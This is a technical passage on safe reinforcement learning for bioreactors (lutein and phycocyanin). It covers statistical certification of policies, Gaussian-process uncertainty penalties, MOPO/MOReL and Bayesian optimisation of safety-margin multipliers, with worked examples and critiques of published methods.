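Petsagkourakis and colleagues start their search with five policies trained with different multipliers, then add as many as 13 more. They test each policy with simulated rollouts and use the resulting Clopper–Pearson bounds both to choose a policy and to certify it. Their theorem gives the final policy 99% confidence, as if it were the only one tested.

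Suppose all 18 policies fall slightly short of the requirement. At 99% confidence, each has at most a 1% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 17%, and at 95% confidence it can reach 60%. The stated confidence no longer applies to the chosen policy, because the choice favours policies with lucky rollouts. The background section described the same kind of selection effect, where the best of a hundred policies looked better than it was.

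The designer can solve this problem by finishing the search, fixing the policy and then testing it on new batches not used in training or selection. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) also draws its test episodes only after fixing the policy. In simulation, the test adds little computation, since 2,995 batches are about 1.5% of the 200,000 that a single training run in the phycocyanin study may use.

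*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) follows the same practice in evaluating three trained controllers. The researchers used a pilot with 16 random seeds to define the event they would count. They specified the final 256 seeds before the evaluation and excluded the results of an earlier study from the calculation. If a policy fails its fresh test, training and testing another brings back the selection effect. The designer can plan for two attempts by testing each at 97.5% confidence, which keeps the overall confidence at 95%.

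That adjustment comes from Boole's inequality, which also allows a correction without fresh rollouts. If each of 18 tests has a probability of at most $\delta/18$ of passing an unsafe policy, the probability that at least one does is at most $\delta$. For a 99.9% requirement at 95% overall confidence, each policy needs 5,884 clean batches instead of 2,995. Testing all 18 candidates would take about 106,000 batches, so a fresh test of the final policy needs far fewer.

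Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$. The designer orders the policies before the test, for example from the widest margins to the narrowest, then tests each in turn using the full $\delta$ and stops at the first that fails. An unsafe policy can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has probability at most $\delta$. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses this method to choose a threshold for selecting offline training data. It compares three procedures with a permitted false-certification rate of 10%. The worst observed rate was 6.3%, and fixed-sequence testing was the most powerful of the three. A Bayesian search picks each new set of multipliers based on earlier results, so the designer would have to order the policies after the search and test them on fresh rollouts.

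When new data are expensive, as with batches from a real plant, the designer may have to train and certify on the same data. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes a method for this. It starts with a policy based on a small part of the data, then repeatedly adds a trajectory on which the policy fails and retrains, until the policy meets the specification on every trajectory left out of training. The resulting bound on the failure probability is tighter when the method has to add fewer trajectories.

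## Putting the learned model's uncertainty into the reward

A test on simulated batches cannot show that the simulator is wrong. A Gaussian process partly indicates where it may be wrong, because its predicted variance is large where it has little data. Mowbray and colleagues use this variance to set the safety margins. They also subtract it from the reward, so that training favours policies that stay where the model has data.

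### From data to a prediction with a variance

A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. A covariance function $k(v,v')$ expresses this as a number that is high for similar inputs and falls towards zero for distant ones. In a dynamics model, the input $v$ is the current state together with the action, and the output $y$ is one variable of the next state. Given a list $y$ of past outputs, the prediction at a new input $v^*$ is a normal distribution with

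$$\mu=k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2=k(v^*,v^*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the covariances between all pairs of past inputs, $k_*$ contains those between the past inputs and the new one, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the output noise. The mean is a weighted sum of past outputs. The variance is the prior variance minus a term that grows as more data lie nearby.

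Take a single input, the covariance function $\exp(-(v-v')^2/2)$ and a noise variance of 0.01. Suppose there are two past measurements, 0.4 at $v=0$ and 0.8 at $v=2$. At $v^*=1$, both entries of $k_*$ are 0.607, and the formulas reduce to

$$\mu=\frac{0.607\,(0.4+0.8)}{1.01+0.135}=0.64,\qquad \sigma^2=1-\frac{2\times0.607^2}{1.01+0.135}=0.36.$$

| Input | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
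| 0 (measured) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 (between the measurements) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 5 (far from both) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the values assumed before any measurement.

A reactor model needs one Gaussian process per state variable. The lutein model has three, for biomass, nitrate and lutein, and each takes the three concentrations and the two control settings as inputs. The data cover 32 batches of six intervals, which give 192 transitions. Mowbray and colleagues chose a covariance function that allows rougher curves than the one above, and fitted its parameters and the noise variance by maximising the likelihood of the data. To check the model, they left out one batch at a time and predicted it from its starting state and control settings. The average errors were 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for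 lutein. This checks the predicted means, but not whether the errors are as large as the predicted variances imply.

### Noise and ignorance

At $v=0$ in the example, the variance $\sigma^2$ is about 0.01. It measures uncertainty about the underlying curve, so a hundred repeated measurements at that point would reduce it to about 0.0001. The next measurement would still vary around the curve with the noise variance $\sigma_n^2=0.01$, however much data there was. Uncertainty about the curve is called epistemic, and uncertainty from measurement noise is called aleatoric. The variance of a prediction of the next measurement includes both, so it is $\sigma^2+\sigma_n^2$.

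Mowbray and colleagues say their predictive variance includes both kinds of uncertainty, but the formula they print leaves out $\sigma_n^2$ and so measures only the uncertainty from limited data. Growth parameters vary from batch to batch, and the fitted model treats at least part of that variation as noise. With enough data, a margin based on the printed formula would shrink towards zero while real batches went on varying. A designer should therefore add $\sigma_n^2$ to the variance that sets the margin. Adding it to the variance penalty would not change how policies rank in batches of fixed length, because it would subtract the same total from every policy's reward.

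### One possible plant per rollout

To simulate a batch, Mowbray and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Copy the real data and draw a starting state.
2. Let the policy choose an action, and compute the mean and variance of each variable's next value.
3. Draw the next state from these normal distributions.
4. Add the state, the action and the drawn next state to the copied data as a noise-free observation, then return to step 2 until the batch ends.

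The next rollout starts again from the real data alone.

Step 4 makes the simulated plant consistent within a batch. Suppose the draw at $v=1$ in the example is 1.2. If the rollout returns to $v=1$, the model predicts exactly 1.2. At $v=1.2$, it predicts 1.22 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Without the added point, it would predict 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.57. Each rollout therefore follows a single curve that fits the data, and the curve varies between rollouts.

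Drawing the model's error independently at each step would understate the risk. Suppose the error in biomass growth has a standard deviation of 0.1 per interval and is the same in all six intervals. The error in final biomass then has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the simulator drew a new error at every interval, the errors would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be only 0.24. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) similarly distinguishes keeping one learned model for a whole episode, which preserves the dependence between steps, from drawing a new model from the set at each step, which generally does not. Measurement noise, unlike model error, does change from one interval to the next.

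This consistency requires a matrix that grows with every step. Memory grows with the square of the horizon and computation with its cube. This hardly matters for the lutein reactor, because six intervals add only a few rows to a 192-row matrix. A task with 1,000 steps would end with about 1,192 rows, which takes 39 times the memory and, if inverted from scratch, about 240 times the computation. Rollouts also cannot share the enlarged matrix, because each has its own invented data.

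### The full shaped reward

At each interval, the policy trains on

$$\tilde R_{t+1}=R_{t+1}-\sum_i\zeta_i\,\sigma_{i,t}^2-\kappa\,\big\|[A^\top x_{t+1}+\xi\odot m_t-b]_+\big\|_p .$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the task reward and gives the policy a reason to make lutein. The second term, the variance penalty, multiplies the predictive variance of each state variable $i$ by a weight $\zeta_i$. It discourages actions whose results the model cannot predict well, even far from any safety limit. The last term is the penalty for breaking the limits after tightening each by its margin $m_{j,t}$, scaled by its multiplier $\xi_j$. (The symbol $\odot$ means that each margin has its own multiplier.)

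In the lutein study, $\kappa$ is 34 and each $\zeta_i$ is 300 divided by the variance of variable $i$ in the data. Except for these weights and the biomass ceiling of 2.6, the numbers in the following example of a final interval are invented.

- The task reward is 15.0.
- The predictive variances of biomass, nitrate and lutein are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1% of their variances in the data. The variance penalty is $300\times0.004=1.2$.
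- The predictive standard deviation of biomass is 0.02, so the full margin is $55\times0.02=1.1$. A multiplier of 0.1 reduces it to 0.11 and puts the tightened ceiling at 2.49. The biomass is 2.52, which exceeds this by 0.03.
- The lutein concentration exceeds its own tightened limit by 0.04. The 2-norm of the two violations is 0.05, and the penalty is $34\times0.05=1.7$.

The shaped reward is $15.0-1.2-1.7=12.1$. Both true limits hold, so the last penalty is entirely for entering the margins.

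The variance penalty can be large compared with the task reward. If every predictive standard deviation were 5% of the variable's standard deviation in the data, the penalty would be 2.25 per interval, or 13.5 over the batch, while the task reward for the batch is about 15.

### Counting the same uncertainty more than once

Predictive variance affects the reward by spreading out the simulated states, widening the margins and entering the variance penalty directly. If the standard deviation of biomass in the example doubles to 0.04 while the biomass stays at 2.52, the variance penalty rises by 0.9. The margin also doubles to 0.22, so the violation of the biomass limit rises from 0.03 to 0.14. This adds another 3.7 to the penalty if that is the only limit the policy breaks. Mowbray and colleagues warn that this overlap may make policies too cautious, and suggest that tuning may reduce the problem.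 But their outer search adjusts only the multipliers $\xi_j$. It can shrink the margins to zero, but it cannot weaken the variance penalty because the weights $\zeta_i$ stay fixed. A later section covers methods that adapt such weights to feedback from the plant.

The opposite error can also occur, because the rollout procedure adds invented observations to the data, which lowers the variance near states the rollout has already visited. In the small example, a single invented point cut the standard deviation at $v=1.2$ from 0.57 to 0.08. If the variance penalty used this reduced value, the policy could lower its penalty by staying near those states, even though the invented points add no information about the plant. The penalty should therefore use the variance computed from the real data alone, while the sampling step uses the enlarged data. The printed reward does not specify which variance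 it uses.

### How the policy trains on it

Since the changes are all in the reward, any reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. Mowbray and colleagues chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can gain by changing the policy. Each round simulates 200 batches and computes the shaped reward at every interval. These rewards and a value function together give each action's advantage $\hat A_t$ over the policy's average. PPO then maximises the average of

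$$\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the action's probability density under the new policy divided by its density under the old one. For an action with an advantage of 2, the objective rises until $r_t$ reaches 1.2 and then stays at 2.4, so a further increase gains nothing. For an action with an advantage of −2, there is likewise no gain from reducing $r_t$ below 0.8.

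They also added an entropy bonus, which they found helpful in training, perhaps because the sudden change in reward at a limit can otherwise trap the policy at a poor local optimum. In testing, the policy always took the most probable action.

### Earlier methods: MOPO and MOReL

Two methods from 2020 established this kind of caution in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy trains from a fixed dataset. Both use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately to predict the next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that uses the average of the networks' predictions as the model's prediction and their mean squared distance from that average as the measure of disagreement. This disagreement serves the same purpose as the Gaussian process's variance.

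Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an error estimate $e(x,u)$ from the reward. They start from an exact formula for the difference between a policy's return in the model and on the plant. At each step, the model may predict a next state that is worth more, or less, than the one the plant would reach, and the difference in returns is the discounted sum of these errors. If $e$ is never smaller than the distance between the model's and the plant's distributions for the next state, then for a suitable weight $\lambda$

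$$J_{\text{plant}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R_{t+1}-\lambda\,e(x_t,u_t)\big)\Big].$$

Maximising the penalised return then raises a guaranteed minimum for the return on the plant. The guarantee covers only the total return, so if the reward already includes a penalty for violations, a policy can break the limits more often than predicted and still meet the guarantee by making more product than predicted.

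In practice nobody knows such an $e$. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and acknowledged that it has no theoretical guarantee. Each standard deviation is one network's estimate of the noise, so despite MOPO's reputation the penalty does not measure disagreement between networks. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that they tried no other estimate, and that later work compared several. The penalty still helped. MOPO scored higher than a similar method without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard simulated-robot datasets. MOPO subtracts a standard deviation, whereas the lutein reward subtracts a variance. Halving the predicted standard deviation therefore halves MOPO's penalty but cuts the variance penalty to a quarter, so the variance penalty is relatively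 weak when the uncertainty is small.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When the policy reaches an unknown pair, the simulation moves to a state called HALT and stays there, and the policy receives a large negative reward at every step. In the practical version, a pair is unknown if the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states.

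### Does predicted uncertainty match real error?

The best recent evidence comes from robots and neural networks, so it applies to Gaussian processes in reactors only by analogy. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot with a penalty on ensemble disagreement. With a penalty weight of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot often stood still. A weight of 1 worked. They also trained a policy on data from the real robot and ran it on the hardware.

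In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the uncertainty estimates in the model that Li and colleagues released. Disagreement between the networks ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it was far too small. If the estimates were accurate and the errors normal, 68% of true values would lie within one predicted standard deviation. The actual share was 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. The estimates were too small partly because the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every network, which keeps the networks from diverging. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share over 100 steps rose to 33%. Consistent rollouts have the same advantage over independent draws.

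A good ranking may be enough for a variance penalty, because the weight can correct a constant error in scale. In Singh's tests, however, the error grew with the horizon, from a factor of 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps, which no single weight can correct. A safety margin depends directly on the scale. Suppose the predicted standard deviation is 6.6 times too small and the outer search selects a margin of 3.4 predicted standard deviations, which for normal errors implies a risk of 0.033%. That margin is only about half a true standard deviation, so the actual risk is 30%. The search cannot reveal this error because it tests each policy on the same overconfident model. Singh did not train any policies, so the practical effect on the robot remains unknown.

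Disagreement may not even rank the model's errors correctly away from the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied models of a simulated running robot. For one family of models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 with actions from a policy for the task, but 0.03 with random actions. Two other kinds of model gave overall correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Disagreement is often informative, but it can stop being so in the unfamiliar regions that the penalty is meant to keep the policy out of.

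*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a different failure in models that compress camera images into an internal state. Long simulated trajectories drifted towards familiar internal states, so disagreement fell while the true error remained high. When those states were also rewarding, the model overestimated the return. A comparison model that predicted physical quantities directly became unstable instead, and its uncertainty rose with its error. The lutein model predicts concentrations directly, so the drift towards familiar states is less likely.

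### Confident errors and unfamiliar starting states

The formula for a Gaussian process's variance contains the past inputs but not the past outputs. If the second measurement in the small example were 8 instead of 0.8, the standard deviation at $v=1$ would still be 0.60, unless the designer refitted the covariance function. The variance shows how close the data are, assuming the covariance function describes the plant correctly. If growth collapses abruptly between two measured light intensities, a model that assumes a smooth curve can have a small variance there and still be wrong. A nitrate sensor that reads 5% low in all 32 batches causes a similar problem, since the model fits the false readings with a small variance. Neither the variance penalty nor the margin accounts for such errors.

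Consistent rollouts do not help either, because a simulated plant can be consistent and wrong. *IMPLY* (2026) shows this with models that predict how an object moves when a robot pushes it. A model that ignores which object the robot is pushing can still make predictions that agree perfectly with one another. Comparing them with two real pushes was enough to expose the error. The equivalent for a reactor would be to run a few new batches under the trained policy, with close supervision.

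The other gap is the starting state. The lutein policy trains on batches whose initial nitrate averages 765 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of about 10. A batch that starts at 800 is more than three standard deviations above the average, so the policy has almost never trained on one like it. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance will probably deteriorate in such cases. The theorem of Kidambi and colleagues has a separate term for this mismatch, which remains even if the model of the dynamics is perfect. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, returns lie between −10 and 10. If the starting states are normally distributed and their average shifts by one standard deviation, that term alone allows the plant's return to be 7.7 below the prediction. The variance penalty can't protect an unusual batch after deployment, because it acts only during training. The deployed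 network will return a light intensity and a nitrate inflow for any starting concentrations, with no sign that the batch is unusual.

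## Tuning the penalty's parameters by Bayesian optimisation

The designer has to choose several numbers in the shaped reward, and their effects are hard to predict before a policy has trained. Mowbray and colleagues fix the penalty weight $\kappa$ at 34 and search only over the margin multipliers $\xi_j$, one for each of their three limits. Petsagkourakis and colleagues also fix $\kappa$, at an arbitrary value of 1 or less, and search over two multipliers. Each trial requires training another policy, so both teams use Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a function's best input in as few evaluations as possible.

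### Exchanging weight for margin

A larger penalty weight and a wider margin both make a policy more cautious, so one can partly replace the other. In the noisy tank, a linear penalty with weight 20 and no margin lets 5% of fills overflow. With a weight of 5, the best target lets 20% of fills exceed the level where the penalty starts. If the penalty starts 0.40 below the true limit, at 9.60, the best target is again 9.18 and 5% of fills exceed 10. For any weight above 1, the margin that gives a 5% risk is

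$$b=\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(0.95)-\Phi^{-1}(1-1/\kappa)\big],$$

where $\sigma=0.5$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

| Penalty weight κ | Fills that enter the penalised range | Margin for a 5% risk | Multiplier on the Cantelli margin of 2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
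| 20 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.5% | −0.16 | none |

All five rows give the same target, but a multiplier between 0 and 1 cannot supply the negative margin in the last one.

The rows are no longer equivalent if the plant differs from the simulator. If the reward triples, the overflow rate rises to 15% with a weight of 20 and no margin, but to 29% with a weight of 5 and a margin of 0.40. If the noise doubles, the first combination still gives 5%, while the second gives 11%. But the smaller weight makes training easier, because estimating the gradient to the same precision takes about a fifth as many fills. When there are several limits, separate multipliers, unlike a single shared weight, let the designer tighten one limit without tightening the rest.

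### The outer loop

The search runs around the whole training procedure:

1. Train a first policy without margins. For lutein this policy ignores the limits altogether. For phycocyanin it trains with a penalty at the true limits, and its simulated batches supply the initial margins.
2. Pick a few sets of multipliers spread over the permitted range and train a policy with each. The phycocyanin study uses five sets.
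3. Run each policy through many simulated batches. Compute its average return and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its probability of staying safe, and turn these into a score.
4. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score from the multipliers.
5. Use the surrogate to choose the next multipliers, train and score a policy with them, and return to step 4.
6. Stop when the score is good enough or the budget of trials runs out.

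The surrogate is a Gaussian process, separate from the one that models the reactor. Its inputs are the multipliers, and each training run gives it just one data point.

New policies start from one that is already trained. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the previous trial's policy, so the first training run takes the most computation. Mowbray and colleagues use the policy trained without the limits. Starting from the previous policy saves more time when successive multipliers are similar. But training may settle on a local optimum that depends on where it began, so the same multipliers could earn different scores at different points in the search. That would violate the surrogate's assumption that the score depends only on the multipliers, apart from random noise.

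### Choosing the next multipliers

Both teams build on *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998). Jones and his colleagues wanted to optimise designs with few runs of slow computer models, such as a car-crash simulation that takes twenty hours. They trace the general approach to a 1964 article by Harold Kushner and their criterion for choosing trials to work by Mockus and others in 1978. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) credits the 1998 paper with making the method widely known.

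A search that always tries the input with the best predicted score can get stuck. Jones and colleagues show this with a function to be minimised, measured at five points. The surrogate's minimum lies at 2.8, very near a local minimum of the true function, so repeated trials there would only measure the wrong minimum more accurately. The search also needs to try inputs where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. An acquisition function combines the predicted score and its uncertainty into one number, and the next trial uses the input with the best value.

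Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far. Let higher scores be better, let $S^+$ be the best so far, and let the surrogate predict a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at some multipliers $\xi$. A trial that scores $S$ improves on the best by $\max(0,S-S^+)$, and the average over the predicted normal distribution is

$$\text{EI}(\xi)=(\mu-S^+)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-S^+}{\sigma}.$$

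Mowbray and colleagues use this function. Petsagkourakis and colleagues minimise their score, so they use the lower confidence bound and try the multipliers with the smallest $\mu-3\sigma$. To maximise a score instead, one would try the multipliers with the largest $\mu+3\sigma$.

Suppose the best score so far is 15.0 and the surrogate makes these predictions for three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | μ + 3σ |
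|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.1 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 15.4 |
| B | 14.8 | 0.6 | 0.153 | 16.6 |
| C | 13.5 | 1.2 | 0.061 | 17.1 |

Expected improvement selects B, even though its predicted score is below the current best, because it has a fair chance of being much better. The confidence bound selects C, whose predicted score is most uncertain. A factor smaller than 3 would make the bound less exploratory. In the five-point example, expected improvement also selects 2.8 first, but it then moves to 8.8, where there is little data.

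Jones and colleagues stop the search when the largest expected improvement falls below 1% of the best value. On two of their four test functions, the search stopped slightly too early, with true errors of 1.7% and 1.9%. One reason is that the formula counts only the gain from the next trial, not what later trials could add. Requiring two consecutive values below 1% cut those errors to 0.5% and 0.6%.

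### Scoring by the safety gap alone

However well the search chooses its trials, it can only optimise the score it is given. Let $L(\xi)$ be the lower bound on the probability of safety for the policy trained with multipliers $\xi$. Petsagkourakis and colleagues minimise the squared gap between this bound and the requirement,

$$U(\xi)=\big(L(\xi)-(1-\alpha)\big)^2.$$

The score rates a bound below the requirement the same as one equally far above it. With a requirement of 99%, bounds of 98.5% and 99.5% have the same squared gap, though only the policy with the higher bound passes. The stopping rule has the same problem. In the first phycocyanin experiment, the search stops once the squared gap is at most 0.0001, which accepts any bound from 98% to 100%. The search could therefore stop at a policy that fails the requirement. It would also stop at the first policy with no failures in 1,000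 batches, however little product that policy yields. The designer can keep the search from stopping at a failing policy by adding the condition $L\ge1-\alpha$ to the stopping rule.

This score does not include reward. With one limit, that may not matter, because the narrowest sufficient margin usually gives the most product. With two limits, a wide nitrate margin and a narrow product-ratio margin may give the same probability of safety as a narrow nitrate margin and a wide product-ratio margin. The squared gap is zero for both combinations, and for others in between, so the score does not favour the most productive one.

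### Multiplying the reward by a safety factor

Mowbray and colleagues changed the score to include the reward. Without its minus sign, their score is

$$S(\xi)=(J-\beta\sigma_J)\,e^{-cU},$$

where $J$ is the average return under the original task reward and $\sigma_J$ is its standard deviation across batches. They set $\beta=0.1$ and $c=1$. The spread term is small. For a policy that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it subtracts 0.01.

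The paper puts a minus sign in front of this score and states the search as a minimisation, but its formula for expected improvement and the last step of its algorithm both assume maximisation. As written, the last step would return the worst-scoring policy in the search. Dropping the minus sign and maximising throughout fixes the inconsistency.

The score also works only if $J-\beta\sigma_J$ is positive. If a policy's return were −10, a larger safety gap would shrink the factor $e^{-cU}$ and raise the score towards zero, so the search would favour unsafe policies. Lutein returns are positive, but a task whose reward is never positive would need a different score.

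At the published value $c=1$, the safety factor is very weak. The lutein requirement is 99.9%, so a policy whose verified probability is only 90% has $U=0.099^2=0.0098$ and a factor of 0.990. It breaks the limits a hundred times as often as permitted and loses 1% of its score. If a policy that exactly meets the requirement has a reward of 15.00, one that is safe in 90% of batches scores higher with a reward of 15.15. The following table shows how much extra reward offsets a given shortfall.

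| Verified probability of safety | Violations relative to the permitted rate | Extra reward that offsets them, c = 1 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 times | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 50 times | 0.24% | 27% |
| 90% | 100 times | 1.0% | 166% |

With $c=1$, 10% more reward is enough to offset a probability of just 69%.

In the tank example, with a penalty weight of 5, a 95% requirement and each policy's overflow probability known exactly, the correct multiplier is 0.18, which gives a target and a score of 9.18. A multiplier of 0.04 gives a target of 9.50, at which 16% of fills overflow, and a score of 9.39. That is the highest score available, so a perfect search would return a policy with three times the permitted risk.

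Raising $c$ reduces the excess but does not remove it. The best-scoring policy overflows in 7.0% of fills at $c=10$ and in 5.25% at $c=100$. Apart from the spread term, the logarithm of the score is $\ln J-cU$, the log of the reward minus a quadratic penalty on the safety gap. The excess remains because a quadratic penalty is flat where the gap is zero, so a small violation always increases the score.

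The lutein policy the search selected nevertheless stayed within every limit in all 500 simulated test batches. The score alone probably doesn't explain this. The fixed weight of 34 may have helped, since it limits how unsafe any candidate can be. In the tank, a weight of 34 with no margin already keeps overflow down to 2.9%. Under a 99.9% requirement, the score with $c=1$ would still choose that policy over one that meets the requirement, but the damage would be limited.

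A very large $c$ creates a different problem. For a drop in safety from 99.9% to 99% of batches to reduce the score by about 10%, $c$ has to be about 1,200. A policy that is safe in 90% of batches and earns 15 then scores 0.0001, and one that is safe in 60% scores practically zero. The surrogate then has to model an almost flat surface with a narrow ridge, and early trials give little indication of where the ridge is. Mowbray and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call a sparser mapping.

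### Treating safety as a constraint on the search

The conflict arises because one number has to represent both reward and safety. Constrained Bayesian optimisation keeps them apart and solves

$$\max_\xi\ J(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\xi)\ge1-\alpha.$$

One surrogate predicts the reward and another predicts the safety bound. A common acquisition function multiplies a candidate's expected improvement over the best policy that has met the safety requirement by the probability that the candidate will meet it. Until some policy meets the requirement, the search can maximise that probability alone.

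Suppose the best passing policy earns 15.0. One candidate has a predicted reward of 15.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only a 0.1% chance of passing. Multiplying its expected improvement of 0.50 by that chance gives 0.0005. A second candidate has a predicted reward of 15.1 with the same standard deviation and a 60% chance of passing, so its expected improvement of 0.14 becomes 0.08, and the search tries it instead. Extra reward cannot make a failing policy the final choice, and the only disadvantage of a policy that is safer than necessary is the product it gives up. Failures also inform the safety surrogate, because bounds of 60% and 90% remain clearly different.

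Engineers already use such methods to tune controllers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites constrained searches for robot manipulation and adaptive control, as well as work on safe Bayesian optimisation, which tries to avoid unsafe trials during the search. Avoiding them matters if the trials run on a real plant, but in a simulator an unsafe trial does no harm and shows where the safety boundary lies.

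A normal distribution is poorly suited to modelling a probability close to 1 because it assigns some chance to values above 1. *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) avoids this by fitting a Gaussian process for binary regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and using it to approximate the smallest tightening that satisfies a chance constraint. In numerical experiments, the resulting controller had a lower average cost than three alternatives. The method tunes a controller that optimises its actions online, but the same kind of surrogate could be fitted to the pass-or-fail results of a trained policy's batches.

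A simpler option is to keep a single score and penalise failure heavily. *PRISM* (2026) tunes the cost weights of a two-armed robot's predictive controller by expected improvement, and gives failed episodes a far larger loss than successful ones. This suits a designer who wants as few failures as possible. If the designer permits a failure rate of 5%, choosing the size of the loss would bring back the difficulties of a fixed penalty on failure.

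### Noisy scores

Scores are noisy because each policy is scored on a limited number of simulated batches and because training is random. Simulating more batches reduces only the first kind of noise. To estimate the second, the designer has to train at least two policies with the same multipliers.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues model the squared gap as the true value plus unbiased normal noise and let the Gaussian process estimate the noise level. Squaring breaks this assumption because errors in either direction increase a gap of zero, so the measured value is slightly too large on average. A more serious problem is that the noise varies greatly between policies. With 1,000 batches and a 99% requirement, the squared gap has a standard deviation of about 0.005 for a policy that is safe in 80% of batches. For a policy that is safe in exactly 99%, it is about 0.000014, more than 300 times smaller.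 (These figures use the observed share of safe batches instead of its lower bound.) A surrogate with one noise level for all policies would tend to treat informative differences near the requirement as noise. Modelling the probability directly makes the noise much more even, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points for the same two policies.

Noise also affects expected improvement, because the best score so far may be a lucky one. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) recommends using the knowledge gradient instead, which measures how much a trial is expected to improve the surrogate's best predicted mean rather than the best observed score. When scores are noisy, it can be worth repeating a trial at the same input, which the noise-free version of expected improvement never does. *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization*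 (2021) points out that, with the knowledge gradient, the final recommendation can be an input the search has never tried. For a controller, that means training and testing one more policy before use.

### The cost of the search

The search in the phycocyanin study trains up to 19 policies, including the first policy without margins. This could take as many as 3.8 million simulated batches, although warm starts should reduce the total considerably. Repeating every trial with a second random seed would double the number of batches.

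The number of limits affects how much computation the search needs, because each limit has its own multiplier. Frazier finds that Bayesian optimisation works best with fewer than 20 inputs and is typically limited to a few hundred evaluations. Setting a separate margin for two process limits in each of twelve intervals would require 24 inputs, so both teams use one multiplier per limit for the whole batch. As a result, the search cannot widen the margin in a risky interval without widening it in the others.

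Jones and colleagues recommend about ten initial trials per input, which would have meant 20 for the phycocyanin study instead of five. On their test functions, coming within 1% of the optimum took 28 and 32 evaluations in total for the two functions with two inputs, 35 for three inputs and 121 for six. Those functions were deliberately difficult, and the effect of a safety margin is probably simpler. Still, five noisy scores are few for estimating how quickly the score changes with each multiplier and how noisy it is. Jones and colleagues also check the surrogate before relying on it, by leaving out each trial in turn and predicting it from the rest.

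Evaluations in recent work on reward design also take a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) searches over the strengths of reward components. Each evaluation again requires reinforcement learning in simulation, so the method aims to improve the reward with fewer simulations. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a language model proposes the form of the reward for robot tasks, and Bayesian optimisation fits the numbers in it. The language model also supplies starting values of a plausible size, so the search does not begin at random. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tunes the weights that distribute a language model's reward over individual words or word fragments. These searches optimise task performance or the quality of the reward, not a required probability of safety.

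### When root-finding is enough

With a single limit, the designer does not need a surrogate. A wider margin normally makes the policy safer, so it is enough to find the margin at which the probability of safety equals the requirement. Mowbray and colleagues mention bisection as an alternative to Bayesian optimisation. In the tank with a weight of 5, it tries the middle of the remaining range each time:

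| Multiplier | Probability of no overflow | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | Reduce the margin |
| 0.25 | 97.3% | Reduce the margin |
| 0.125 | 91.7% | Increase the margin |
| 0.1875 | 95.1% | Stop |

After four trials, the policy is within 0.2 percentage points of the requirement. But bisection never returns to a range it has ruled out, so one misleading test can permanently exclude the right value.

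*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs much less computation per trial. Its controller has one network that estimates the return of each action and another for each limit that estimates the worst future violation after that action. At each interval, the controller searches for the action with the highest estimated return among those whose predicted violation plus the margin is zero or less. Because the margin is not part of the trained networks, changing it changes the controller's actions immediately, and a new trial needs 1,000 simulated batches but no new training.

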